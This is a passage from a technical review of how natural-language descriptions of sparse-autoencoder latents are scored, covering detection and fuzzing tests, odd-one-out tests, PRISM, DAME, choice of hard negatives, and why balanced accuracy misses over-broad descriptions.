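| Fading meaning | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

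Both latents have a mean sensitivity of 0.60 and, if specificity is 0.95, a balanced accuracy of 0.775. Testing on decile 10 alone would give balanced accuracies of 0.975 and 0.95, so both descriptions would look excellent.

The two rows have different shapes, and a test with ten contexts from each decile would usually show a difference this large. But different causes can produce the same shape. If the share of B rose gradually, from 5% in decile 10 to 80% in decile 1, the first row would be identical to the second.

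We can distinguish the two latents only by the contexts the judge misses. In a test with 100 activating contexts, the judge misses about 40 for each latent. All the contexts it misses for the first latent are about B, so adding B to the description raises sensitivity to 1. Those it misses for the second are all weak forms of the same meaning, so adding a second topic to the description would not help.

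### Reading and grouping the missed contexts

The following procedure sorts the missed contexts by cause.

1. Collect the activating contexts that the judge rejected. Mark the active tokens, and record each context's decile separately.
2. Add an equal number of non-activating contexts with random tokens marked, as a control, and shuffle everything.
3. Without looking at the description or the deciles, group the contexts whose marked tokens or surrounding text share a pattern.
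4. Reveal which contexts are controls. Discard any group in which controls are about as common as missed contexts.
5. For missed contexts that fit no group, read the earlier text that the model saw, because a 32-token context may have cut off what the latent responds to.
6. Compare each group with the original description. Its contexts may fit the description after all, in which case the judge was wrong. Otherwise, decide whether they are close variants of the described pattern, weaker forms of it or something unrelated.
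7. Write a description for each unrelated group and test it on new activating and non-activating contexts.

The controls are needed because people readily find patterns in random text. If a reader can group the controls as easily as the missed contexts, the groups are probably imaginary and the missed contexts may be noise. The last step guards against a similar mistake, because three or four contexts out of 40 can resemble one another by chance.

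The procedure can miss rare meanings. In a test with 100 activating contexts, a meaning that accounts for 5% of a latent's activating contexts has an 88% chance of appearing at least three times, but one that accounts for 2% has only a 32% chance. The researcher can address this by testing more activating contexts, and can concentrate on the deciles with the lowest sensitivity.

### Finding the odd one out of five

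A test that doesn't use descriptions can rule out a faulty description as the problem. Paulo and Belrose compared people with language models on an odd-one-out test, which shows four contexts that activate the latent, all from the same activation decile, and an intruder that activates a different latent. The intruder has random tokens marked, about as many as the activating contexts have on average. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and a latent's score is the accuracy averaged over deciles.

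The latents in the human comparison came from SAEs for four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model. In a July 2025 preprint, Paulo and Belrose were right 65% of the time across 56 latents. For the version published at ICLR 2026, they extended the comparison to 105 latents and were right 64% of the time. In both versions, accuracy in the highest deciles was 78%, a third of latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%, so Paulo and Belrose may not have recalculated these figures for the larger sample.

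The scores for individual latents are imprecise because each latent got only 10 to 20 human trials. With 15 trials, a score of 64% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

Accuracy was up to 20% higher in the highest decile than in the lowest, but it was well above chance even in the lowest, so weak activations are not all noise. For the latents with the highest scores, accuracy stayed above 75% in the low deciles too. This partly reflects how Paulo and Belrose grouped the latents. They used average accuracy over all deciles, so a latent that did badly in several of them could hardly reach the top group.

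The test also helps to separate a second meaning from noise. Suppose a solver recognises A and B perfectly and looks for a text that matches none of the others. For the invented latent with two meanings, it always succeeds in deciles 10 and 9. In the lower deciles, each of the four activating contexts is equally likely to be A or B. Half of the time they split three to one, so the lone context and the intruder both lack a match, and the solver has to guess between them. Otherwise, only the intruder lacks a match. The solver's accuracy is therefore 75% in the lower deciles and 80% overall.

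If the B contexts were instead noise with nothing in common, each would look like another intruder, and accuracy would fall to 37.5% in the lower deciles and 50% overall. Sensitivity in a detection test would be 0.60 in both cases.

| Cause | Detection in low deciles | Odd-one-out accuracy in low deciles |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow description | Low | High |
| Second meaning | Low | Somewhat reduced |
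| Fading meaning | Low | Depends on how recognisable the weak forms are |
| Noise | Low | Low |

A high score on this test is not evidence that a latent has only one meaning. With a score of 80%, the invented latent would rank close to the top third of the latents that people judged, even though 40% of its activating contexts are unrelated to the rest.

### When the odd text comes from another decile

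In the other version of the test, described earlier, all five contexts activate the latent, but one comes from a different decile. Paulo and Belrose expect that if a latent is monosemantic and binary, indicating only whether its concept is present, contexts from different deciles should look alike and accuracy should be near 20%. If the latent measures how strongly the concept is present, distant deciles should be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones, and it shouldn't matter whether the odd context comes from the higher or lower decile.

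Averaged over 3,700 latents, accuracy was 51% at finding one weak context among four strong ones and about 13% at finding one strong context among four weak ones, which fits neither pattern. When most of the contexts came from a low decile, Llama 3.1 70b essentially never did better than chance, whichever decile the odd one came from.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents can't be both binary and monosemantic. They think some latents probably measure degree perfectly, but found no clear evidence of any. Their conclusion leaves open whether a typical latent has several meanings, one graded meaning or a single meaning mixed with noise.

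An average of 51% doesn't strictly justify the word "most". If binary, monosemantic latents scored 20% and all others scored 100%, the others would have to make up only 39% of latents to produce that average. But perfect accuracy is unrealistic. If the others scored 78%, as people did with true intruders in the highest deciles, they would have to make up 53%.

The two directions probably differ because strong contexts resemble one another more than weak ones do. A weak context with an unusual meaning stands out among four similar strong ones, but when a strong context is placed among four varied weak ones, the model is likely to pick one of the weak ones instead. The invented latent shows the same asymmetry. Its ideal solver, choosing from the smallest group of matching texts, finds a decile 1 context among four from decile 10 with 60% accuracy and succeeds 20% of the time in reverse. With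 noise in place of B, the figures are 60% and 2.5%. The measured 13% is between the two reverse figures, but it averages over latents of many kinds, so it can't show how common each cause is.

Paulo and Belrose also compared deciles using a small text-embedding model. Even for distant deciles, the AUROC reached only about 0.7, so the contexts at different activation strengths differ, but for most latents they don't look like two clearly separate topics.

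### Steering at different strengths

Descriptions written from the contexts that activate a latent most strongly can also fail to predict the effect of steering with it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied how much of a latent's direction they added and compared the resulting text with the latent's label.

The researchers' clearest case is a latent in Gemma-2-2B-it whose strongest activations suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", together with comparisons between AI and humans. Without steering, 97.2% of the answers to three introspective questions contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the speaker is a language model. When the researchers subtracted 200 units of the latent's direction, disclaimers fell to 61.1%. The share of answers in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%, and the text remained about as varied.

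Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that the label names only one of two styles that the same direction controls. However, steering did not completely replace one style with the other, since every steered answer used the "we" voice and 61.1% also had a disclaimer.

A similar latent in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct gave a less coherent result. Adding 500 units reduced disclaimers from 87.5% to 34.4% and produced a contemplative voice, but only 12 of 96 answers passed the researchers' check for repetition and vocabulary variety. Screening the model's 50 top-ranked latents revealed no other coherent switch.

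The study bears only indirectly on weak activations. It varied the size of an artificial addition to the model's activations, whereas deciles rank the values a latent takes on ordinary text. The Gemma result even depends on subtraction, while an SAE latent never has a negative value. The study provides evidence that a label based on the strongest contexts can cover only part of a direction's effects on output. Testing whether the label also misses part of what activates the latent requires activating contexts.

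### Several descriptions for one latent

If a latent has several meanings, an explainer could describe each one separately. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a method for this that works on both neurons and SAE latents.

PRISM runs 512-token excerpts of web text through the model and computes the latent's mean activation over each excerpt. It selects 1,000 excerpts spread evenly from the 99th to the 100th percentile. A text-embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector, and k-means clustering divides the vectors into five groups of similar excerpts. For each group, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 excerpts with the highest mean activation, with the most active tokens highlighted, and writes a description.

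PRISM gives every latent five descriptions, even if the latent has only one meaning. It estimates how polysemantic the latent is from the average similarity between the descriptions. One GPT-2 XL neuron got five descriptions that nearly all mentioned units of time, which suggests a single meaning. Another, which OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic, got descriptions of things as different as quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

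To test a description, Gemini writes ten texts that contain the described concept. The score is the AUROC, here the probability that such a text activates the latent more strongly than a random control text does.

| | Best of five descriptions | Average of five | Single description from an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
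| Gemma Scope SAE latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

For neurons, the best of the five descriptions scores much higher than the single description, but the average of the five is about the same. Some of the advantage comes from choosing the best of five after seeing the scores. With descriptions taken at random from other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The gain from 0.65 to 0.85 is therefore a fairer measure of PRISM's success, and it is still large.

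PRISM did not beat the earlier method on SAE latents, and the scoring formula may be partly responsible. As printed, the formula gives no credit when both texts activate the latent equally, and a sparse latent's activation is often zero on both. If the code follows the formula, the score for SAE latents can fall below 0.5 even when the description does no worse than guessing.

PRISM's sampling is a more serious limitation for finding meanings among weak activations. It takes the top 1% of all excerpts, counting those on which the latent never fires in the total. If a latent fires in 20% of excerpts, this is the strongest 5% of its activating excerpts. For the invented latent with two meanings, all of these would be about A, so PRISM would produce five similar descriptions and a score indicating a single meaning. If a latent fires in fewer than 1% of excerpts, the top 1% includes all its activating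 excerpts, from weakest to strongest.

The PRISM study also sampled excerpts from other parts of the activation range, but only for GPT-2 XL neurons. The best-of-five score was 0.85 with excerpts from the top quarter of the range and 0.69 with excerpts from the lowest quarter, close to the 0.65 for random descriptions. The test favours the top quarter because it gives higher scores to descriptions of text that activates the neuron strongly, so a correct description of weakly activating text could get a low score.

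Researchers could still use the clustering step on contexts from every decile, or on those that a detection judge missed. But an ordinary embedding model may group contexts by subject and ignore the active tokens. It would probably separate passages about buffer solutions from those about *Buffy* and hide the spelling that the marked words share. Paulo and Belrose ran into a related problem when they used embeddings to score latents. With an off-the-shelf model, their scores correlated at 0.42 with those from the human odd-one-out test. The correlation rose to 0.78 after they trained the model on contexts with marked tokens.

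### Ranking texts by activation strength

A judge could also use the description to rank contexts by how strongly they activate the latent. In October 2026, Zhang and Wang proposed such a test, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME). A latent's dominance is its share of the total activation of all latents on an input, averaged over inputs. DAME samples latents from each quarter of the dominance ranking so that it doesn't miss a few very active latents among thousands of minor ones.

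For each latent, the explainer reads the 20 most strongly activating sequences and writes one sentence, which it is told to keep to at most 15 words. The judge then answers 20 questions. Each question presents one strongly activating text, one from a middle group and one from the weakest group, which may include texts where the latent is zero. The score is the share of questions in which the judge orders all three texts correctly. Random guessing would succeed one time in six.

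The ranking captures differences in activation strength that yes-or-no tests often miss. Zhang and Wang tested this on 80 synthetic latents by comparing the correct description with one that swapped the strongly and moderately activating texts but kept the same set of activating texts. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 latents, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

Across the main set of SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average and the rest scored 64.1%. Zhang and Wang take this as evidence that dominant latents are more polysemantic. The difference is small and varies by model. Dominant latents scored lower in 75% of SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, but in only 42% to 50% of SAEs for three Qwen3 models, which is about what one would expect if dominance had no effect.

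Synthetic data offer more direct evidence, because the researchers knew which concepts were present. They trained 105 SAEs on activations built from 128 concepts. The activations of the most dominant latents correlated at 0.45 with the best-matching single concept and at 0.62 with the best-matching "concept A or concept B" target. For the other latents, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.36. One would expect a polysemantic latent to respond to either of two concepts, although the dominant latents also matched single concepts better than the others did.

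As Zhang and Wang acknowledge, a high DAME score does not establish that a latent has one meaning. A second meaning can even raise the score. Suppose the invented latent has 2,000 activating contexts. The explainer's 20 examples, the strong texts and the middle texts are then the 60 strongest contexts, all about A, while half of the weakest texts are about B. When the weakest text is about B, a judge given a description of A will put it last and guess the order of the other two, so it succeeds half of the time. When all three texts are about A, it succeeds one time in six, which makes its overall score 33%. If the description also mentioned B, the judge could no longer tell that the B text was the weakest, and the score would fall to 17%, even though the description would then be correct for every activating context.

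A low score can also occur when a latent's meaning doesn't change, because the explainer is given only the strongest sequences and may write too narrow a description.

### Description length and lists of meanings

The word limit on descriptions could lower a polysemantic latent's score. To test whether this explained why dominant latents scored lower, Zhang and Wang tried limits of 15, 30 and 60 words on 2,240 latents from 28 SAEs.

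| Word limit in the instruction | Average words written | Correct rankings | Dominant latents minus the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23.0 | 57.3% | −4.5 points |
| 30 | 29.3 | 58.9% | −4.1 points |
| 60 | 35.5 | 60.2% | −4.8 points |

Longer descriptions helped slightly, but they didn't help dominant latents more than others. The test is weak evidence about what unlimited length could achieve, because the actual descriptions grew by only 12 words. The explainer exceeded the shortest limit and used only about half of the longest one. Allowing longer descriptions also doesn't help an explainer list meanings that are absent from the 20 strongest sequences.

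In detection, by contrast, a description that lists a polysemantic latent's meanings can get an excellent score. If a latent has five unrelated meanings, and each independently fits 1% of non-activating contexts, a description that lists all five can have a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. Its balanced accuracy is then 0.975. With 20 meanings it would still be 0.91. The score measures whether the description covers the latent's activations, and a list does this as well as a single concept.

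Whether the list deserves its score depends on what the description is for. "Chess or tax law" is more useful than "chess" to someone who wants to know why a latent fired on a new passage, because it gives both possible answers. But the same score is misleading to someone measuring whether an SAE has separated concepts. A strict word limit is a poor solution, because it also penalises a single meaning that takes many words to explain. Paulo and colleagues' instruction not to list possible interpretations has a similar drawback, since it discourages an explainer from reporting two real meanings.

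It is better to let the explainer list meanings and score each one separately. For the invented latent, A covers 60% of activating contexts and B covers 40%. If the meanings don't overlap and together cover all activating contexts, with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, a convenient summary is the effective number of meanings,

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

The effective number of meanings is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of contexts that each meaning covers. It is 1 for a latent with one meaning and 2 for a latent with two equally common ones. The invented latent's meanings cover 60% and 40% of contexts, so its effective number is 1/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 1.9. If the second meaning covered only 5%, the number would be 1.1. A researcher can report this number beside the detection score, along with the share of activating contexts that no listed meaning covers. The shares should come from a sample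 across all deciles, because the invented latent's strongest contexts all have the same meaning and would give an effective number of 1.

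## Choosing non-activating examples and a summary statistic

A detection test also needs contexts in which the latent is zero, and researchers usually sample these at random from a corpus. Paulo and colleagues write that the choice of non-activating examples needs further refinement. Random text rarely matches even an over-broad description, so the judge can correctly reject nearly all of it, and the description still scores high.

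### Random text and the "stop" latent

Suppose that, out of 100,000 contexts, 30 contain "stop" after "don't" or "won't" and activate the latent, while another 270 contain "stop" but don't activate it. A judge given the description "the word stop" accepts all 300 and is wrong about 270. But a random sample of 100 non-activating examples has a 76% chance of containing none of those 270, in which case the judge makes no mistakes and the description gets a balanced accuracy of 1.

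The table compares three descriptions on the assumption that the judge applies each one literally. The F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, is calculated over all 100,000 contexts.

| Description | Balanced accuracy, random negatives (average) | Balanced accuracy, negatives containing "stop" | F1 on the whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The word stop" | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| "Stop after don't" | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
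| "Stop after don't or won't" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With random negatives, the overly broad description loses 0.001 and the overly narrow one loses 0.17. The broad description has the lower F1 on the whole corpus, because it leads the judge to accept nine wrong contexts for every right one.

The imbalance matters when people try to improve descriptions by raising their scores. Paulo and colleagues suggest using scores as a feedback signal for training explainers. An explainer trained on this test would barely raise its score by adding "after don't or won't" to "the word stop", and its score would fall whenever the judge misapplied the qualification.

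EleutherAI acknowledged in its 2024 post that random counterexamples are a weak signal for precision. The team expected the problem to get worse as SAEs get larger and their latents become more specific.

### Contexts from neighbouring latents

The same post describes a harder version of detection called neighbour scoring. It relies on feature splitting, the tendency of a larger SAE to have several specific latents where a smaller one has a single general latent. Contexts that activate one of these specific latents should be good counterexamples to a vague description of another.

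Each latent has a decoder direction, which the SAE adds to its reconstruction in proportion to the latent's activation. The team compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. For each latent under test, they found the ten most similar latents and took the ten contexts that most strongly activated each one. These contexts replaced the random non-activating examples.

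Balanced accuracy fell from above 80% to about chance, then rose again when the team used more distant neighbours. The team concluded that the descriptions were not precise enough to separate similar contexts, but added that the judge's errors did not explain the whole drop. Similar latents often fire on the same text, and the team had not filtered out such cases, so some of the supposedly non-activating examples may have activated the latent. The judge would have been correct to accept those examples.

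Overlap could account for part of the drop, but a rough calculation suggests that it would have to be very large to account for all of it. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of activating contexts and 10% of random text, for a balanced accuracy of 0.80. For balanced accuracy to fall to 0.50 at the same sensitivity, the judge must accept 70% of the neighbours' contexts. If it still accepts only 10% of those that do not activate the latent, all of the neighbours' contexts would have to be activating ones. If the shared contexts are unusually easy to recognise and the judge accepts 95% of them, an overlap of 71% would be enough.

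Anyone repeating the test can remove the overlap by keeping only contexts in which the recorded activation of the latent under test is zero on every token.

Even then, a low score would not prove that the description was wrong. McCann (2026) points out in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* that many distinct latents fit the same description. Suppose one latent fires on court citations in criminal cases and its neighbour on those in civil cases, and the explainer describes both as "court citations". The description helps predict where each latent fires in ordinary text, but the scoring judge can't use it to tell the two latents apart.

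Random negatives therefore test whether a description captures a latent's general subject, while neighbours' contexts test whether it distinguishes the latent from similar ones. The second test matters when a researcher has to choose one latent out of several similar ones, for example to steer a model, but is unnecessary if they only want to know the latent's general subject.

### Similar text and shared words

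Other methods search for difficult examples in the text itself. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) select "close negative sentences" by similarity, and they report that these falsify descriptions more effectively. They argue that existing descriptions tend to be too broad and overlook polysemanticity, so they have the explainer write a description in structured components and refine it step by step with a tree-based method.

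Delphi's option for harder non-activating examples is of this kind. According to delphi's documentation, it compares examples using a text-embedding model and the search library FAISS. Researchers turn it on by setting `non_activating_source` to "FAISS". The candidates come from the non-activating pool, which avoids the overlap that complicated the neighbour test.

Choosing non-activating examples by similarity of meaning makes the test harder for some latents than for others. For a latent that fires on text about food, the search should return other passages about food, which are needed to test whether a description is too broad. The contexts of the "stop" latent share a word but not a subject, so the closest match to a sentence about a child who won't stop crying may be another sentence about a crying child, without the word "stop".

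For latents like this one, non-activating contexts that contain the tokens on which the latent fires most often are a better choice. A researcher can find those tokens in the recorded activations without an embedding model. If every context had to contain "stop", the sample would include mentions of bus stops and orders to stop, and the description "the word stop" would fail.

For fuzzing, the researcher also has to put the wrong mark on "stop" deliberately, because the default test marks random tokens. With the invented numbers above and one mark per 32-token context, a random mark would land on "stop" about once in 12,000 examples. Choosing contexts that contain "stop" raises this to one in 32, which is still too rare.

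### Counterexamples written by a model

A language model can also write counterexamples to test a particular description. In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that proposes a description of a latent and then tries to refute it. The agent writes texts that should not activate the latent if the description is right, then runs them through the model to check. For one latent, it wrote sentences about music videos to test whether the word "video" was enough to activate it. The results showed that the latent responds to recorded evidence, not to videos in general.

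The agent can also write pairs of sentences that differ only in the supposed cause of activation. For the "stop" latent, a pair might be "the buses don't stop here" and "the buses all stop here". If only the first activates the latent, the cause must be in the words that differ. Two passages from a corpus would differ in many other ways, so comparing them would not isolate the cause.

Parkhamchuk and Payne put the agent's cost at $0.39 to $1.70 per latent, including writing the description. A detection test with 100 contexts costs about $0.006 per latent at the 2024 prices given earlier. Over 27 latents, the agent's descriptions also scored lower on detection, averaging 80.9% compared with 85.1% for delphi's, although the agent found better descriptions for some latents that delphi had described badly. As the researchers revised its instructions, the agent wrote more descriptions in delphi's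 style because these scored higher.

Model-written examples are best for refuting a description, since one clear counterexample is enough to show that it is too broad. They are less suitable for estimating how often a judge would be wrong on natural text, because the kinds of mistake they test for depend on the model that writes them.

*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) shows why it can be worth choosing non-activating examples that test for a particular kind of mistake. The paper concerns latents that researchers find by comparing activations on step-by-step reasoning with activations on other text. Phrases such as "let us reason step by step" and "therefore" accompany reasoning so regularly that, according to the paper, sparsity can cause a latent to respond mainly to the wording. If such a latent fires on "therefore" but is described as "logical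 reasoning", random text would rarely expose the error. A proof written without the usual connecting words would expose it, because the description fits the proof but the latent stays at zero.

### When a hard negative has the wrong label

The harder the negatives, the more the result depends on where the SAE sets the boundary between zero and non-zero. In a TopK SAE with k = 32, for example, only the 32 most active latents keep their values on each token, so a latent can be zero on a passage that fits its meaning because 32 others were slightly stronger. A search for the most similar non-activating text will tend to find such passages, and the test counts an error when the judge accepts them.

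Recording the latent's value before the rule sets it to zero would reveal these cases. The researcher could then leave out contexts where the latent fell just short of the cutoff, and report how many there were. Reading a sample of the accepted negatives is a simpler check. If most of them fit any reasonable account of the latent's meaning, the low specificity is weak evidence about the quality of the description.

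### Precision when the latent is rare

Random and hard negatives both leave open how often the judge is right when it accepts a context from ordinary text. This is the precision at the latent's natural frequency. If the latent fires in a share p of all contexts, and the judge has sensitivity s and specificity t, precision is

sp / (sp + (1 − t)(1 − p))

Suppose that s is 0.80 and t is 0.95 on random text, so that balanced accuracy is 0.875.

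| Share of contexts that activate the latent | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (the balanced test) | 0.94 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.016 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0016 |

At a frequency of one in 1,000, specificity would have to rise to 0.9992 for precision to reach 0.50 with sensitivity unchanged. Balanced accuracy would rise only from 0.875 to 0.90, so a small gain in the usual score can correspond to a thirtyfold gain in precision.

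This matters when someone uses a description to predict where a latent will fire, for example by having a judge search a large corpus for matching text without running the SAE. At a precision of 0.016, more than 98% of the matches would be false positives. A reader makes the same kind of mistake by concluding that the latent must be active on a passage because the passage fits the description.

Balanced accuracy is still the better summary for comparing two explainers, two prompts or two sets of latents. Precision at natural frequency depends so heavily on p that it would mostly rank latents by how often they fire. In the table, precision ranges from 0.14 down to 0.0016 with the same judge and the same quality of description. Base rates are also irrelevant when a reader starts from a latent that has already fired, because sensitivity is what matters then.

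Precision at natural frequency is also hard to measure. Sampling contexts at their natural rate would not work, because if a latent activates in one of every 1,000 contexts, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no activating context. Zhang and Wang raise this objection to yes-or-no tests on random text. Precision can instead be calculated from a balanced test, but this requires a very accurate estimate of specificity. A judge that makes no mistakes on 100 random negatives could still have a false alarm rate as high as 3%. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and the same frequency, its precision could be anywhere from 0.026 to 1.

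The judge's errors add to the difficulty. If it wrongly accepts 1% of unrelated contexts, even a perfect description of such a latent can't have a measured precision above about 0.09, and that figure would mostly reflect the judge's error rate.

A compromise is to calculate precision on a narrower set of contexts where the latent fires more often. In the invented corpus, the latent fires in 0.03% of all contexts but in 10% of the contexts containing "stop". Testing the judge on a random sample of those contexts gives a precision of about 0.10 for the description "the word stop" and 1 for "stop after don't or won't". A few hundred contexts are enough to distinguish such values.

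### Removing and adding labels

To compare statistics, Oikarinen and colleagues asked whether a score would fall if someone made a correct description worse. Their first example is a neuron that fires only on pets. They use six images, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three. They score four descriptions by recall, precision and intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one. The last column of the table adds balanced accuracy, calculated from the same images.

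| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as the correct description, "pet", and precision gives "dog" and "cat" the same perfect score as "pet". IoU and balanced accuracy both score "pet" highest.

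Balanced accuracy works here only because all the non-activating images show animals. If the set also included 994 pictures of furniture, a judge given "animal" would correctly reject all of them. Its specificity would rise from 0 to 0.997 and its balanced accuracy from 0.5 to 0.998, well above the 0.83 for "dog". Recall, precision and IoU would not change for any of the four descriptions. The furniture has the same effect as random text in a detection test.

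The missing labels and extra labels tests, described earlier, apply this idea to real neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on 18 metrics, using real neurons in eight settings covering image and language models, and idealised neurons that match their concepts perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in every test. The table gives the results on real neurons for the metrics most relevant to detection, with correlation for comparison.

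| Metric | Score fell with half the labels missing | Score fell with extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
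| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, and AUC is the same as AUROC. Of the 18 metrics, only the five in the lower half of the table clearly passed, and two others gave inconclusive results. Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable, and they advise against relying on any of the failing metrics alone.

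Recall fails the extra labels test completely because it uses only the activating inputs, while all the extra labels are on other inputs. Top-and-random sampling fails for a similar reason. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that oversampling the strongest activations makes even correlation behave more like recall. Ordinary accuracy has a different weakness, because most inputs neither activate the neuron nor fit the concept, and these inputs dominate the score regardless of the results on the rest.

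Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories in place of random labels and got essentially the same results. They did this because the errors in real descriptions may not be random. Someone who describes a pet neuron as "animal", for example, adds bears and monkeys rather than arbitrary images.

### Why balanced accuracy and AUC miss extra labels

The effect of each change on balanced accuracy follows from its definition. Suppose that a neuron is active on a share p of inputs and that the labels start out perfect. Removing half of them lowers sensitivity to 0.5 and leaves specificity at 1, so balanced accuracy falls to 0.75 however rare the neuron is. Doubling the number of labels leaves sensitivity at 1 and puts a false label on p/(1 − p) of the inactive inputs. Balanced accuracy becomes

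1 − p / (2(1 − p))

| Share of inputs that activate the neuron | Fall in balanced accuracy | Fall in F1 | Fall in IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.056 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Oikarinen and colleagues counted a fall only if it exceeded 0.001, so balanced accuracy fails for neurons that are active on fewer than about one input in 500. In their tests on idealised neurons, every metric except recall passed the extra labels test when the neuron was active on more than 10% of inputs, and failures appeared as activation became rarer. Most SAE latents are well within the range where balanced accuracy fails.

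AUC has the same problem. If the judge gives only yes-or-no answers, AUC equals balanced accuracy. With graded answers, it compares the judge's scores across pairs of activating and non-activating contexts. The contexts that an over-broad description wrongly covers are a tiny fraction of non-activating text, so they appear in a tiny fraction of the pairs. Using the judge's token probabilities therefore does not make random negatives harder.

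Switching to F1 would not fix a standard detection test, even though F1 passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests. They calculated F1 on activating and non-activating inputs in their natural proportions. On a test with 100 activating contexts and 100 random non-activating ones, the extra labels for a latent with p = 0.001 would add only 0.1 false positives on average. F1 would fall by 0.0005, the same as balanced accuracy. The F1 scores that delphi prints have this limitation unless the negatives are hard.

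Balanced accuracy distinguishes correct descriptions from unrelated ones nearly as well as F1 does. In the ranking experiment described earlier, where Oikarinen and colleagues scored correct and incorrect pairings of neurons and concepts, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.81 for F1, 0.80 for balanced accuracy, 0.77 for AUC and 0.67 for recall. Most of the incorrect concepts in such an experiment are probably unrelated to the neuron, not broader versions of the right one, so the main weakness of balanced accuracy would seldom affect the result.

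A high detection or default fuzzing score on random negatives is therefore good evidence that a description is neither unrelated to the latent nor much too narrow, provided that the activating contexts cover the latent's whole activation range. It is weak evidence that the description is not too broad. To test for that, researchers can keep the random negatives, add a separate set of hard ones, and report specificity on each. Pooling the two sets would hide any difference in specificity between them and make the score depend on their proportions. With the description "the word stop", balanced accuracy would be about 0.75 if half of the negatives contained "stop" and about 0.95 if one in ten did.

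## How stable and comparable the scores are

A detection score of 0.74 is hard to interpret without knowing what a worthless description would score on the same test, and how much the score would change with different text, a different judge or a different wording of the description.

### What worthless descriptions score

Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Paulo and colleagues also measured less obvious baselines. The table gives median scores, with the interquartile range in brackets.

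| What the judge scored | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random descriptions | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |
| Latents from an SAE with random weights | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
| Gemma 2 9b neurons, counting only the 32 most active per token | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) |
| Gemma 2 9b SAE with 16,000 latents | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
| Gemma 2 9b SAE with 131,000 latents | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |

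A quarter of the random descriptions scored at least 0.58 on detection. If these scores roughly follow a normal distribution, one in twenty exceeds 0.67. Pure guessing on 200 contexts would produce a score above 0.56 only one time in twenty. Some random descriptions probably fit by accident. For example, a description of news reports would partly fit any latent that fires mostly in news. A score of 0.60 for a single latent is therefore weak evidence that its description is right.

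Researchers can get a baseline for their own test by shuffling the descriptions among the latents and scoring them again with the same judge and contexts. This also shows whether the judge can succeed without using the description.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) shows that fuzzing examples can be classified accurately without the description. It examines 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 latents of GPT-2 small. A rule that accepts an example whenever its centre token is marked has a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that judged the same examples. The rule probably works because the activating examples are centred on a token where the latent fires.

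The judges showed little sign of using this shortcut. Each judge saw only 16 examples in which the centre token suggested the wrong answer, and the judges rarely chose that answer. They did score higher on latents for which just counting the marks was informative. In Paulo and colleagues' contexts, the active tokens can be anywhere, so the centre token should not reveal the answer.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

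The random SAE in the table processed activations from a trained language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead randomised the language model and trained the SAEs normally.

They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model. A third version used the model's weights from before training. As a control, they kept the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so that a word such as "stop" had no consistent representation.

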